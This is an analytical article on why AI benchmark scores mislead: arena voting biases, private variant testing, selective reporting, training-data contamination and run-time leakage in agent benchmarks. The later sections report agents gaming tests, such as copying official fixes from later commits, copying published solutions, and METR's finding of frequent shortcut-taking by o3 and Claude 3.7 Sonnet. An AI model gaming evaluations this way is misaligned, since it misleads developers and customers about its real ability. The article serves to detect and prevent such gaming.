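Voters who don't know the right answer may well take a long, neatly formatted reply for a careful one. LMSYS (2024), the research group behind the site, introduced an adjustment for answer length and for the number of headers, bold phrases and list items. It estimates how much these features affect votes and removes that effect from the rating, but it can't remove some similar influences, such as tone. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site found two more biases in May 2026, in battles that it had inserted into ordinary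 chats. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and they favoured models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the chat.

### The Leaderboard Illusion

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) made the most detailed case that developers were exploiting LMArena. It combined records of 2 million battles, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. Many of the researchers work at Cohere, which enters its own models on the leaderboard, and they disclose this.

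LMArena let developers test unreleased models under code names, see the results privately, and publish only the variant they preferred. To count these tests, Singh and colleagues collected random battles from January to March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. They attributed 27 private variants to Meta in the run-up to Llama 4, 10 to Google and one to the start-up Reka. They found another 16 from Meta on the separate leaderboard for images. These counts are approximate because models sometimes misidentify their maker. The researchers also couldn't see the private scores, so they couldn't show how much Meta gained from choosing among its variants.

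To see what a developer could gain from submitting more than once, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four models between them. They also submitted two different candidates for Aya-Vision-32B, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. The margins of error were around 20 points or more, so chance easily explains the 17-point gap between the copies. The 38-point gap between the candidates is a little larger than chance usually produces, and probably reflects a real difference in what voters liked.

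The other complaint was that developers can collect the prompts users send to their models, so a company whose models appear more often gets more data. The study estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%. A single model from either company appeared in up to 34% of battles on its busiest day, compared with 3.3% for Reka. The prompts help predict later ones, since 7.3% of those from December 2024 were repeated word for word in January.

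Singh and colleagues tested the effect of Arena data by training three versions of a small model, with Arena data making up 0%, 30% or 70% of the mix. The data made the model much better at Arena-style prompts but no better at academic questions. On ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult Arena prompts where another AI model judges the answers, the three versions won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of comparisons against Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Their scores on the academic test MMLU were 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%.

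The study also found that LMArena had almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. This can distort the ratings of the models that remain. If users start asking for more code, a retired model that codes well can't benefit, and its old results still count in the ratings of its former opponents.

### Which of LMArena's objections hold up

In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena answered that the effect of private testing is small. The study's summary box puts the gain from 10 variants at about 100 points, while its main text puts the gain from 20 variants at about 50. Both figures come from simulated variants, not real ones, and depend on how far apart those variants are. LMArena's strongest point, made in *Feedback on Figure 7*, is that the simulation mixes luck with real differences between variants. When LMArena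 simulated identical variants, it found an excess of about 11 points for the best of 50, with 3,000 votes each.

That number is plausible. A rating from 3,000 votes has a chance error of roughly 5 points, and the highest of 50 such ratings should be too high by about 2.25 times that, or roughly 11 points. With only 1,000 votes per variant, the chance error is larger and the highest rating should be about 19 points too high, enough to move a model several places.

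LMArena adds that the excess fades as new users vote. It does, but slowly if the old votes still count, because doubling the total number of votes only halves the excess. Developers also quote their scores on launch day, before the new votes exist.

The identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B did also score within the margin of error of each other, but this doesn't answer the complaint. A developer that publishes the higher of two such scores still benefits from chance.

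LMArena defends selecting variants that really are better. In a statement The Decoder quoted, LMArena said it was "a positive thing" if testing helps models fit millions of people's preferences. That seems right when the developer releases the variant it tested and readers share the voters' preferences, but it doesn't justify hiding how many variants the developer tried.

LMArena says the process was fair because every provider could test as many variants as its capacity allowed, and that Cohere itself had tested nine, more than OpenAI or xAI. It had published a policy on unreleased models in March 2024. But LMArena also promises in its reply that a future policy will "explicitly state" that everyone may test multiple variants, and Singh and colleagues saw no academic lab doing so, so some developers probably didn't know they could. Pre-release testing was common. LMArena's *Celebrating Community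 Impact* reports more than 300 pre-release tests, alongside about 400 public models.

Two remaining disputes are mostly about wording. LMArena put the share of open models at 40.9% and said the study had reported 8.8%. The study's 8.9% covers only fully open-source models. Adding its 29.7% for other open-weight models gives 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure. LMArena also objected to the claim of a 112% gain from Arena data, because the gain was measured on ArenaHard, which has no human voters. The objection is fair if anyone applies the number to LMArena ratings, but the paper's abstract presents it as an ArenaHard result. The later conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* keeps both the 112% figure and the count of 27 variants, although its abstract no longer names Meta.

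### The rules in late 2026

LMArena changed its rules within a month. Its May 27, 2025 policy openly allowed every provider to test several variants. If a developer had tested more than 10 in parallel, the score would be marked "provisional" until the released model had 2,000 fresh votes. In September 2025, LMArena replaced this with a "preliminary" mark for any model it had tested anonymously before release. The new rule covers more models but requires only "enough" fresh votes to remove the mark, without specifying a number.

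As of April 30, 2026, Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, required a developer that wanted a score before the public release to confirm in writing that the tested model was identical to the one it would release. If the two differed, Arena would remove the score until it had tested the public version. These rules address what happened with Maverick. In 2025 LMArena had promised to share all the votes behind the leaderboard so that anyone could reproduce it, but the 2026 policy offered only "a fraction" of the data.

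The table compares the study's recommendations with the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, as they stood in late October 2026.

| Recommendation by Singh and colleagues | Arena's rule |
|---|---|
| Publish the score of every variant tested | Not adopted. Results go privately to the developer, which can withdraw a variant |
| Limit private variants, for example to three at a time | No fixed limit, only the system's capacity |
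| Retire closed and open models in equal proportion | Not adopted |
| Choose pairings that reduce uncertainty fastest | Mostly equal chances for public models, with adjustments |
| List every retired model | Adopted |

Arena also shows a "rank spread" beside each rank, which is the best and worst place the model could hold given all the models' margins of error. Readers can see, for example, that a model in second place might belong in sixth. They still can't tell whether it was the developer's only candidate or the best of 27.

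### Leaving out benchmarks and rivals

A developer can also leave out a benchmark on which its model did badly. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues point out that developers choose which results to publish and sometimes build the test themselves, as Anthropic did with BioMysteryBench, a biology benchmark it used for Claude Fable 5.

Developers often have an innocent reason for leaving out a benchmark. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that neither GPT-5.6 nor Claude Opus 5 launched with a score for MMLU or MATH-500. The best models had come close to the maximum on both, so the scores no longer separated them. But the paper warns that a developer may also omit a test because of its cost or for strategic reasons.

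The simplest way to find dropped benchmarks is to compare the new table with the one from the developer's previous launch. If the old model scored 95% on a missing benchmark, the benchmark was probably no longer useful. If it scored 60%, there was room to improve, and a third-party score for the new model is worth looking for. Rivals' tables can also help. To choose which benchmarks to audit, *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) collected every benchmark in the main tables of five launch reports, merged different spellings of the same name, and kept those that at least two reports cited. Readers have reason to ask why a benchmark on such a list is missing from one developer's table.

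A switch to a new benchmark, or a new version of an old one, is easiest to judge when the developer also tests its previous model on it. Without that score, readers can't tell whether the new model is more capable or the test suits it better. The version number and the benchmark's maker are also worth checking.

To spot a missing rival, the reader needs a list of the competitors' newest models on launch day and has to check for blank cells as well as missing columns. A blank can be justified. OpenAI, for example, left Claude Fable out of three science benchmarks because of refusals. It is mildly reassuring when a developer includes benchmarks on which a rival did better, as Anthropic did in its table for Fable 5.2, which shows Google's model ahead on AutomationBench.

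It is unclear how much this selection distorts the overall picture. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared nine benchmarks on which a leading lab had published a score of its own with ten on which none had. If labs were tuning their models to the tests they report, or publishing only flattering results, models should look more capable on the nine, but the study found no statistically significant difference. With only 19 benchmarks, it could have missed a moderate effect, and an average over many models is weak evidence about any single launch table.

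### What a developer can do about it

The easiest remedy is to name the exact variant. Arena has become stricter about this. In December 2025 it renamed "grok-4-fast" to "grok-4-fast-chat" because the old name didn't make clear which variant Arena had tested. Its entries now often include a date, an effort setting or a harness.

A developer can also state how many variants and runs it tried. Yang and Chen want leaderboards to ask for this number and for a record showing that the developer fixed its list of candidates before seeing any results. Outsiders can't verify the number on their own, but because it is specific, staff or leaked logs could show that it is false.

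Selective omission becomes much harder if the developer commits to a list of benchmarks in advance. Researchers already make similar commitments when they test other companies' models. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) registered its full protocol on March 25, 2026, along with a rule for which future models would count. The researchers then ran it on six models released later, so they couldn't have adjusted the test to the results. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) locked its scoring criteria in a file whose history shows every change, and its software stopped if a provider returned a different model from the one specified.

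A developer could do the same by announcing at one launch which benchmarks it will report at the next. It would need to add new tests as old ones become too easy, but it could label them as additions and keep reporting the old ones. Reed and colleagues recommend a looser commitment for chemical and biological risks. Developers would publish in advance what kind of results would indicate a substantially higher risk, but could revise that view later.

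If a developer chooses the variant on one set of tasks and scores it on another, luck in the selection doesn't inflate the published score. This works whether the developer tried 3 variants or 300, and nobody has to know the number. But splitting a benchmark makes the score less precise. Halving a 500-task benchmark raises the standard error of an 80% score from 1.8 to 2.5 percentage points, so a developer that also wants a precise score needs more tasks.

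## Test questions in the training data

Contamination, or training on test material, can raise a score even when the developer ran every test properly and published every result. Choosing a model variant using half of a benchmark and scoring it on the other half doesn't solve this problem, since both halves may be in the training data.

### How test questions get in

Most benchmarks are public, and developers train models on enormous collections of web pages. A web crawler may pick up the benchmark's own files, or a forum post that quotes a question and its answer. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommends putting benchmark files behind a password and filtering training data for canary strings, unique markers that benchmark makers put in their files. Neither measure helps when someone copies a question elsewhere without the marker.

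Test questions can also enter training data through public code repositories. SWE-bench, a coding benchmark, takes its tasks from problems that programmers reported and fixed in 12 open-source Python projects. If a developer trains a model on those projects, the training data may include the fixes and the release notes, even if the developer left out the benchmark itself.

Developers also train on synthetic data, which other AI models write, often by rewording existing text. Some of this data prepares models for specific benchmarks. Many benchmarks have a separate training set, which developers can legitimately use. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) describes training on reworded training sets from 25 benchmarks and cites similar data in the models Olmo 3 and Nemotron 3. If test questions get into the source text, rewording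 makes them hard to find.

Finally, a developer can include the test set on purpose, as critics alleged Meta did with Llama 4. Readers cannot tell from the score alone whether test questions were included deliberately or by accident.

### How much memorised questions add

Suppose a model has memorised a share c of the questions and always gets them right. On the others it succeeds at a rate p, its true skill. Its expected score is

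c + (1 − c)p

A model with 60% skill that has memorised 20% of the questions therefore scores 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 68%.

| True skill | 5% memorised | 20% memorised | 50% memorised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 33.5% | 44% | 65% |
| 60% | 62% | 68% | 80% |
| 90% | 90.5% | 92% | 95% |

The gain is c(1 − p), so the same leak helps a weak model more than a strong one and makes them look closer in ability than they are.

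A model that has seen a test question doesn't always remember the answer. In *CleanScore*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) deliberately trained four small models on test questions, and accuracy on those questions rose by an average of 25 percentage points. At that rate, leaking a fifth of a benchmark would add about 5 points to the total score. The formula also assumes that the memorised questions are as hard as the rest. If the model would otherwise get them wrong, the gain is close to c.

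### How developers screen for them

The usual screen looks for shared word sequences, called n-grams. Software splits each test question and each training document into overlapping runs of, say, five words and flags documents that share runs with a question. *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) scores a pair of texts by dividing the number of five-token runs they share by the number of distinct runs across both. A match is only a lead until one of the researchers has checked the original source. Two texts may share a stock phrase or quote the same document without either containing the test question.

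A reworded test question easily gets past this screen. "Maria buys 12 eggs and uses 5 of them. How many eggs are left?" and "Tom had a dozen eggs before he cooked 5. What number remains?" are the same problem but share no two consecutive words. Translation works just as well. Opoku and Banahene cite a 2023 study by Yang, Chiang and colleagues in which reworded and translated test questions got past n-gram screening, and a 13-billion-parameter model trained on them matched far larger models.

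Embeddings can catch some of these copies. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, so texts with similar meanings have similar lists. A developer can flag any training document whose embedding is close enough to that of a test question, but the similarity threshold is hard to set. Two egg problems with different numbers and answers may have nearly the same embedding, so a low threshold would remove legitimate practice material, while a high one would miss loosely reworded copies. Computing embeddings for trillions of words also takes much more computation than matching strings.

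A developer can avoid the search by testing on tasks written after it collected its training data. Two coding benchmarks, SWE-bench-Live and SWE-rebench, keep adding recent problems for this purpose. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) object that such collections are small and cover fewer kinds of problem. The protection is also temporary, because the next model may train on this year's tasks.

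### How outsiders look for them

Outsiders who can't see the training data have to infer contamination from how the model behaves. The most direct way is to ask the model to recite the test. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about SWE-bench tasks for up to 15 turns each, changing its approach as it went. GPT-5 could see the official fixes, so for the strongest cases a separate AI judge checked that it hadn't revealed too much.

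OpenAI published examples of all three models reproducing details of benchmark tasks. GPT-5.2 wrote out the exact fix for one task when given a fragment of its description. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's ID number, reproduced details of both the description and the fix. This is strong evidence that the models' training data included these particular tasks. OpenAI didn't report how often this happened, so the examples don't show how much of the benchmark the models had memorised.

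Chen and colleagues estimated the rate of leakage in SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of SWE-bench. Human experts revealed each task to the models piece by piece and looked for details in the models' answers that hadn't yet been revealed. For every model, they found evidence of leakage on more than 65% of the tasks. The 65% figure seems high, because it includes cases where a model named only the right file or function, which a model that knows the project well could sometimes guess. For more than 18% of the tasks, the models recalled parts of the actual fix or its tests, which is much harder to explain unless the models had seen them in training.

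A model may remember enough to solve a task without being able to quote it, so a failure to recite proves little. Outsiders can instead compare scores on original and reworded questions. Chen and colleagues did this with whole code projects. They renamed files and functions (QuerySet could become LedgerSuite), reordered the code and rewrote parts of it without changing what it did. The success rates of four models fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points, and renaming lowered them the most.

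Chen and colleagues also disguised tasks that were newer than the models, to check whether disguised code was simply harder to work with. The success rate on those tasks held up, although the models needed more steps. The rate on the older tasks therefore probably fell because the models no longer recognized the code. They may have been familiar with a famous project rather than with the test's answers, but neither kind of familiarity would help a customer with private code.

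Without such a check, a comparison with reworded questions can be badly wrong. Opoku and Banahene cite work by Xiao and Cheng on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, in which models that had never trained on the test still scored about 21 points lower on the reworded version.

Testers can also write new questions that match the old ones in style and difficulty. GSM1k is a set of new problems written to match GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. Some families of models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems, while others scored about the same. This method can also reveal a model that has practised heavily on one type of problem without memorising any of the questions. It works only if the new questions are as hard as the old ones.

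Testers can also check whether a model assigns a higher probability to a benchmark's questions in their published order than in a shuffled one, which may indicate that it trained on the benchmark file. This test requires the model's probabilities, which some services don't return. A benchmark's maker can also plant random markers in the questions before release and later check whether a model has learned them.

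### What a clean result doesn't prove

*CleanScore*, published in September 2026, tests how much the comparison with reworded questions can miss. Opoku and Banahene first used the method on five open-weight models, with 200 questions from GSM8K and 200 from the science test ARC-Challenge. They had two new versions with the same answer written for every question, and wrote a separate set of private questions to measure how much rewording alone affects a score. No advantage on the public wording met their criteria in any of the ten combinations of model and benchmark.

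They then tested whether the audit could detect a real advantage. In simulations with a ten-point advantage on the public wording, the full audit detected it only 5% of the time on GSM8K and 11% on ARC-Challenge. So a clean result from an audit of this size rules out only very large effects.

Learning a question also helps a model answer reworded copies of it, which is a bigger problem. When Opoku and Banahene leaked 100 GSM8K questions to each of four small models, accuracy rose by 25 points on the leaked wording and by 19 on reworded versions the models had never seen. The audit measures only the difference between these gains, about 6 points, so it misses roughly three quarters of the effect. That share is uncertain and could be anywhere from half to all of the effect. One model, StableLM-2-1.6B, gained more on the new versions (21 points) than on the leaked wording (18 points).

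Leaked test questions raised a model's ARC-Challenge score by 49 points, but the audit showed no gap between its scores on the original and reworded questions. The reworded questions kept the same answer options, so a model that had memorised the right option could still recognise it. When the options were reworded too, about 20 points of the gain remained.

These models had at most 1.7 billion parameters, and the leak was deliberate and concentrated, so the proportions may be different for a frontier model whose training data contained a question once among trillions of words. Even so, in any audit of this kind, a lower score on reworded questions is evidence of contamination if a control rules out extra difficulty, but a model that scores equally well may still have learned the answers. The drop that Chen and colleagues measured could likewise understate how much earlier exposure raised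 the models' scores.

### Why OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is an example of a benchmark with both contamination and faulty tests. OpenAI created it in 2024 by having software engineers review 1,699 SWE-bench tasks and keeping 500 that seemed clear and fair. In each task, the model gets a project's code and a description of a problem, and has to write a fix that passes hidden tests. The score became standard in launch tables. By February 2026, the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to limits of the models or flaws in the benchmark.

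OpenAI examined 138 tasks that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each task. At least 59.4% of the tasks had serious faults. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details of the solution that a correct fix didn't need. In another 18.8%, they checked for features that the description didn't mention, and 5.1% had other problems. One task's tests require a function called `get_annotation`, which the description doesn't mention, so a correct fix that uses a different name fails.

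The 59.4% applies only to tasks OpenAI chose because they were hard. It amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark's 500, and there may be more faults among the tasks OpenAI didn't audit. Even 16% is well above the 5–10% error rate that the research group Epoch AI had estimated in *SWE-bench Verified*. If nobody could solve those 82 tasks without inside knowledge, the highest honest score would be about 84%, less than three points above the best result at the time.

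The faulty tests increase the advantage a model gets from contamination. Even a good programmer can't guess a name that the task description leaves out, but a model that has memorized the original fix can supply it. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called `edit_only`, and the model's private reasoning included the detail that this parameter was added in about version 4.1 of the software. Memorization may not explain all 31 successes, but they account for 6.2 points of the model's score, about as much as the field had gained in six months.

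OpenAI concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training. It stopped reporting the benchmark and asked other developers to do the same. That conclusion seems right for the small differences between top models in early 2026, but it is a weaker reason to dismiss the much larger gains of earlier years.

### What auditors found in its successor

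OpenAI instead recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark from the data company Scale AI with 731 public tasks. Contamination was rarer in the same recitation test, and no model could reproduce a complete fix. But the new benchmark turned out to have many of the old one's other faults.

In May 2026, the company Datacurve had a language model judge solutions to 30 randomly chosen tasks from SWE-Bench Pro. The benchmark's tests had rejected 24% of the correct solutions and accepted 8.5% of the wrong ones, according to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*. Datacurve was promoting a rival benchmark, so it had an interest in the result, but others reached similar conclusions. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, includes one reader's audit of the full set, which found 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable.

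OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of Scale's coding benchmark after less than five months. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* (2026) dates the withdrawal to July 8. The best models' scores had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit in which AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 27.4% of the tasks broken. A separate group of engineers judged 34.1% broken, and OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30%. Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models had copied solutions from the projects' histories during the test, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

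Scale AI and Reflection AI published a repaired version in October. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that 391 tasks were repaired and 89 removed, leaving 642. These changes affected 66% of the original tasks, but 223 of the repaired tasks needed changes only to their grading files. Excluding those 223 tasks, the figure is 35%, close to what OpenAI's engineers had found.

Many of the repairs simply made the tests' requirements explicit. In one task, the tests required a program to list an application as "Sample", but the description led models to write "Sample.app". No model had solved the task before the repair, but all five systems that Dan and colleagues checked solved it afterwards. Stating such requirements should also make memorised fixes less useful, since the model no longer has to recall a detail it couldn't work out.

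Claude Opus 5 scored 99.4% on the new version, but it's hard to know how much of that is skill. Jarmak (2026) argues in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* that a score shows capability only if the tests reject wrong solutions and the model hasn't already seen the right ones. The repairs improved the tests, but Dan and colleagues acknowledge that the public fixes are older than the models and that their safeguards can't stop models from memorising them during training.

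### Soofi S and GPQA Diamond

In July 2026 Elie Bakouch, an outsider to the project, found that the model Soofi S 30B-A3B had trained on lightly reworded questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions on which many developers report scores at launch. The model had trained on them for ten epochs, or full passes. A German research consortium had just released Soofi S, an open model for German and English funded by the country's economy ministry. The consortium had also published a detailed account of its training data and much of the data itself, and Bakouch found the questions by examining this material.

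Droste and colleagues confirmed that the test questions were in the training data and explained how they got there. Their dataset QA-base was supposed to contain only reworded training sets. GPQA has no training set, but all its test questions are in a single group that Hugging Face, the site that hosts it, labels "train" by default. The team's software selected data by this label, so it included the test questions, and the team trained on reworded versions in English and German.

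The explanation is believable because the same mistake brought in test questions from three other benchmarks (TruthfulQA, BLiMP and Inverse Scaling). The team hadn't reported scores on any of them, so it had nothing to gain from including their questions.

Nothing unusual had shown up during training. The model's GPQA Diamond score rose steadily from 32.3% to 43.4% in the later phase that included QA-base, but its score on the coding test HumanEval rose more, by 18.3 points. QA-base made up only about 0.05% of the data for that phase. Some of the 11-point rise on GPQA Diamond may be real learning, but separating it from the effect of the leak would require retraining the model without the test questions.

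The team published a corrected report by July 24, according to The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026). The team removed the GPQA results, including a claimed lead of 9.6 points over NVIDIA's comparable Nemotron model, and recalculated the averages for all 16 models in the comparison, which it says didn't change the rankings. It also withdrew a group of supposedly held-out benchmarks because GPQA was among them. Ellamind ran a separate check on private questions and confirmed the other results, but it is a member of the consortium, so its check was not independent.

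The team now keeps an approved list of genuine training sets and screens its training data for word sequences that match the tests it uses. The list is probably the more important change, since word matching could easily miss reworded questions like these.

Nicolas Flores-Herr of the Fraunhofer research institute IAIS, a member of the project, argues that the incident shows the value of openness, because outsiders could find the problem only by looking at the published data. This argument suits the team, but it seems correct. The team's own monitoring had missed the leak, and a comparison with reworded questions might have missed it too, since the model had trained on reworded copies.

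Outsiders could catch few other developers this way, because even open-weight models rarely come with their training data. If another developer made the same labelling mistake, outsiders could look for signs of it only in the model's behaviour, so the lack of a similar discovery is not a sign that its training data is cleaner than Soofi S's.

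## Answers that a model finds during the test

A model that never saw a benchmark's questions in training may still find the answers while it takes the test. The cause is run-time leakage, a fault in the test environment that gives the model access to the answers. This rarely affects benchmarks that are just lists of questions, because the model sees only the questions. But an agent, a model that uses tools over many steps, can open files, run programs and sometimes search the web, and it may find the answers in any of these ways.

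The scoring code can be faulty too. It usually checks only the result of an agent's work, such as whether a program passes certain tests, so it may accept work that doesn't solve the task. Neither fault requires dishonesty by the developer, which often uses an environment that the benchmark's makers built. The developer may not notice the problem unless someone reads the run logs, which record what the model did and saw in each attempt.

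*Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls a score misleading only if the test made a shortcut available and the scoring code gave credit for the result. If a model opens a file of answers but submits its own work, its score still counts. A score can also be misleading when the model has done nothing suspicious. One benchmark in the study gave full marks to an empty submission.

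### Later commits in SWE-bench

In SWE-bench, a model has to solve a problem that the programmers of a public project have already fixed. As Epoch AI explains, the scoring code runs tests that failed before the original fix and should now pass, and tests that passed before it and should still pass. Each task needs its own isolated environment, which testers create from a stored template called a Docker image.

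A project's code normally comes with a history of its commits, or saved changes. In SWE-bench, the full history includes the commit that later fixed the problem the model is asked to solve. The benchmark's makers wrote code to remove later commits, but it didn't remove all of them, so in some test environments a model could look up the official fix.

Users discovered the fault in 2025. On the forum Hacker News, one member of the SWE-bench team called it "simply a classic bug", and the team began distributing repaired environments. In a run that one reader quoted, the model wrote that the problem was already fixed in later versions of the software and that it would apply the same fix.

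The maintainers wrote that the fault had affected a tiny fraction of agents in a tiny fraction of their runs. They had read many logs without noticing it, and thought that only recent models had begun to exploit it, perhaps because their training had rewarded shortcuts. But a reader pointed out that the team had made only a quick preliminary search and had no automatic way to check old runs. The reader still thought the estimate was probably right, and it is plausible, but the team had not counted the affected runs.

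A score that depends on future commits overstates how much the model can help a customer with an unsolved problem, because that customer has no such commits to consult. Some readers defended the models by pointing out, correctly, that a good programmer would also check whether someone had already fixed the problem.

The repair also didn't reach everyone automatically. Anyone who had downloaded the old images kept the fault until they replaced them.

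### IQuest-Coder-V1

On January 1, 2026, IQuestLab, the AI research division of the Beijing hedge fund Ubiquant, released a family of open-weight coding models called IQuest-Coder-V1. The lab claimed a score of 81.4% on SWE-bench Verified, the checked subset of 500 tasks that OpenAI stopped using the following month because of contamination and faulty tests. The score was remarkable for a model with 40 billion parameters. The *IQuest-Coder-V1 Technical Report* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists Claude Opus 4.5 at 80.9% and GPT-5.1 at 76.3%.

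In a Hacker News thread about the release, one reader suspected that IQuestLab had trained the model on test data. But IQuestLab had published its run logs, and outside readers found runs in which the model had looked up later commits containing the fixes. Ofir Press of the SWE-bench team replied that the team had already corrected this problem and advised testers to use the updated code and images.

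IQuestLab then repeated the test in the official environment and corrected the score to 76.2%, according to aicybr's *IQuest-Coder-V1* (2026), a blog review dated January 4. The review attributes the original score to outdated Docker images. IQuestLab's repository page, *IQuest-Coder-V1*, and its technical report both give 76.2% without mentioning the original 81.4% or explaining the correction.

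The correction lowered the number of solved tasks from 407 (81.4%) to 381 (76.2%), a smaller drop than the number of suspect runs would suggest. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model had copied roughly a quarter of its correct answers from the commit history. Counting all of those tasks, about 100, as failures would reduce the score to about 61%. The model apparently solved most of them again when it could no longer see the later commits, though it may have remembered some fixes from its training. The 76.2% is therefore a better estimate of its performance than either 61% or 81.4%, but it is still a first-party score.

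### What the published logs made possible

The reported correction came only about three days after the release because the logs were public. Without the logs, outsiders would have had to run the model on hundreds of tasks themselves. Using the repaired images, they would probably have got a lower score without knowing why.

Publishing the logs also made an honest mistake more believable. One Hacker News reader wanted to be charitable because IQuestLab had published the evidence against its own score. Another agreed that it was an oversight but criticised the researchers for apparently not looking at a single output. Both points seem fair. If a quarter of the successful runs were affected, a random sample of ten successful runs would have had a 94% chance of including an affected one.

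IQuestLab's repository now contains its evaluation code and what the lab calls the complete logs for its SWE-bench Verified result, so outsiders can check the corrected score in the same way.

Published runs also let researchers study other faults without paying to run the models again. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, took solutions by five models from runs published by Epoch AI and paid maintainers of the original projects to review them. The maintainers would have rejected many of the solutions that passed the tests. They judged whether the code was good enough to add to their projects, which is a stricter standard than SWE-bench's, so a rejected solution may still have fixed the problem.

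### How widespread the faults are

Wang and colleagues at UC Berkeley built an AI system that looks for ways to score highly on a benchmark without doing its tasks. They used it on ten popular agent benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. On nine of the ten, it scored nearly 100% without solving any tasks. It reported 219 separate flaws across the ten.

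This audit measures how vulnerable the benchmarks are, not how many published scores are wrong. The auditing system was looking for shortcuts, whereas a model in an ordinary test is told to solve the task. But models sometimes take shortcuts without being told to. Wang and colleagues cite METR's observation that OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in more than 30% of evaluation runs.

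Many of the faults are also hard to repair. A first round of patches stopped nearly all the original shortcuts, but on a second search the system found enough new ones that only four benchmarks had become much less vulnerable. Further rounds on those four reduced the share of vulnerable tasks to below 10%, and to zero on two of them. Benchmarks in which the agent and the scoring code share an environment may need a new design.

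Shao and colleagues instead looked for shortcuts in 2,385 logs of runs on 15 agent benchmarks. An AI judge, GPT-5.5, assessed suspicious passages, and software checked that the evidence the judge cited was in the logs. The table shows some of the results.

| Benchmark | Runs examined | Share affected |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Science | 494 | 67.0% |
| AutoLab | 36 | 66.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (suspicious runs only) | 106 | 21.7% |
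| SWE-bench Pro (suspicious runs only) | 130 | 10.8% |
| Terminal-Bench (suspicious runs only) | 52 | 7.7% |
| DeepSWE | 111 | 4.5% |
| MLS-Bench Lite | 139 | 0% |

Shao and colleagues had selected runs that already looked suspicious, so the 21.7% for SWE-bench Verified isn't an estimate for the whole benchmark. The audit found no supported fault in nearly four out of five of even these runs. A strange action in a log is therefore only a reason to investigate further.

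The Frontier Science figure covers only successful runs. In most of the affected runs, the model had found the scientific paper behind the question and copied its solution. Runs that closely matched the paper scored 0.85 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the others scored 0.40. Shao and colleagues compared the judge's verdicts with human labels on 53 of the runs. The judge had missed 9 of 38 copied solutions and wrongly flagged 2 of 12 genuine ones, so the true share may be somewhat higher than 67%.

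Whether a run counts as affected can also depend on what the benchmark is meant to measure. In one AutoLab run, the model submitted a published optimal design for a sorting problem without any search of its own. Shao and colleagues counted this as misleading, which makes sense if the task is meant to test discovery, though a customer who only needed a good design would probably be satisfied.

Four of the five sets of runs with no affected cases came from internal benchmarks at Tencent, where some of the researchers work. The result is plausible because private tasks are less likely to have solutions online, but outsiders can't check it.

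### How to check an agent's score

A developer or outside tester can catch most of these problems with the steps below. Epoch AI's documented setup for SWE-bench Verified is a good example of the first three.

1. Isolate the environment. Epoch AI runs the tasks in a minimal Linux container. Reference solutions, hidden tests and scoring code should be out of the model's reach.
2. Remove later history. Epoch deletes all commits made after the original problem report, so the model can still consult the earlier ones.
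3. Cut or log network access. Epoch blocks it completely, because the fixes are also available online.
4. Read a sample of successful runs, and search all the logs for signs that the model found an answer.
5. Re-score the test with suspect runs counted as failures.
6. Publish both scores, with the logs if possible.

A model isolated from the web may do worse in a test than in real work, because programmers normally use the web. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, tried a compromise when it reran SWE-bench Pro and SWE-bench Multilingual. It removed the history until scoring and blocked the network except for sites that supply standard software components. It then compared the results with those from the usual harness and reported a growing gap. Cursor prefers benchmarks built from private code, where agents can use their normal tools without finding the solution online. Cursor has an interest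 in this argument because it has its own benchmark of this kind, but the argument seems sound.

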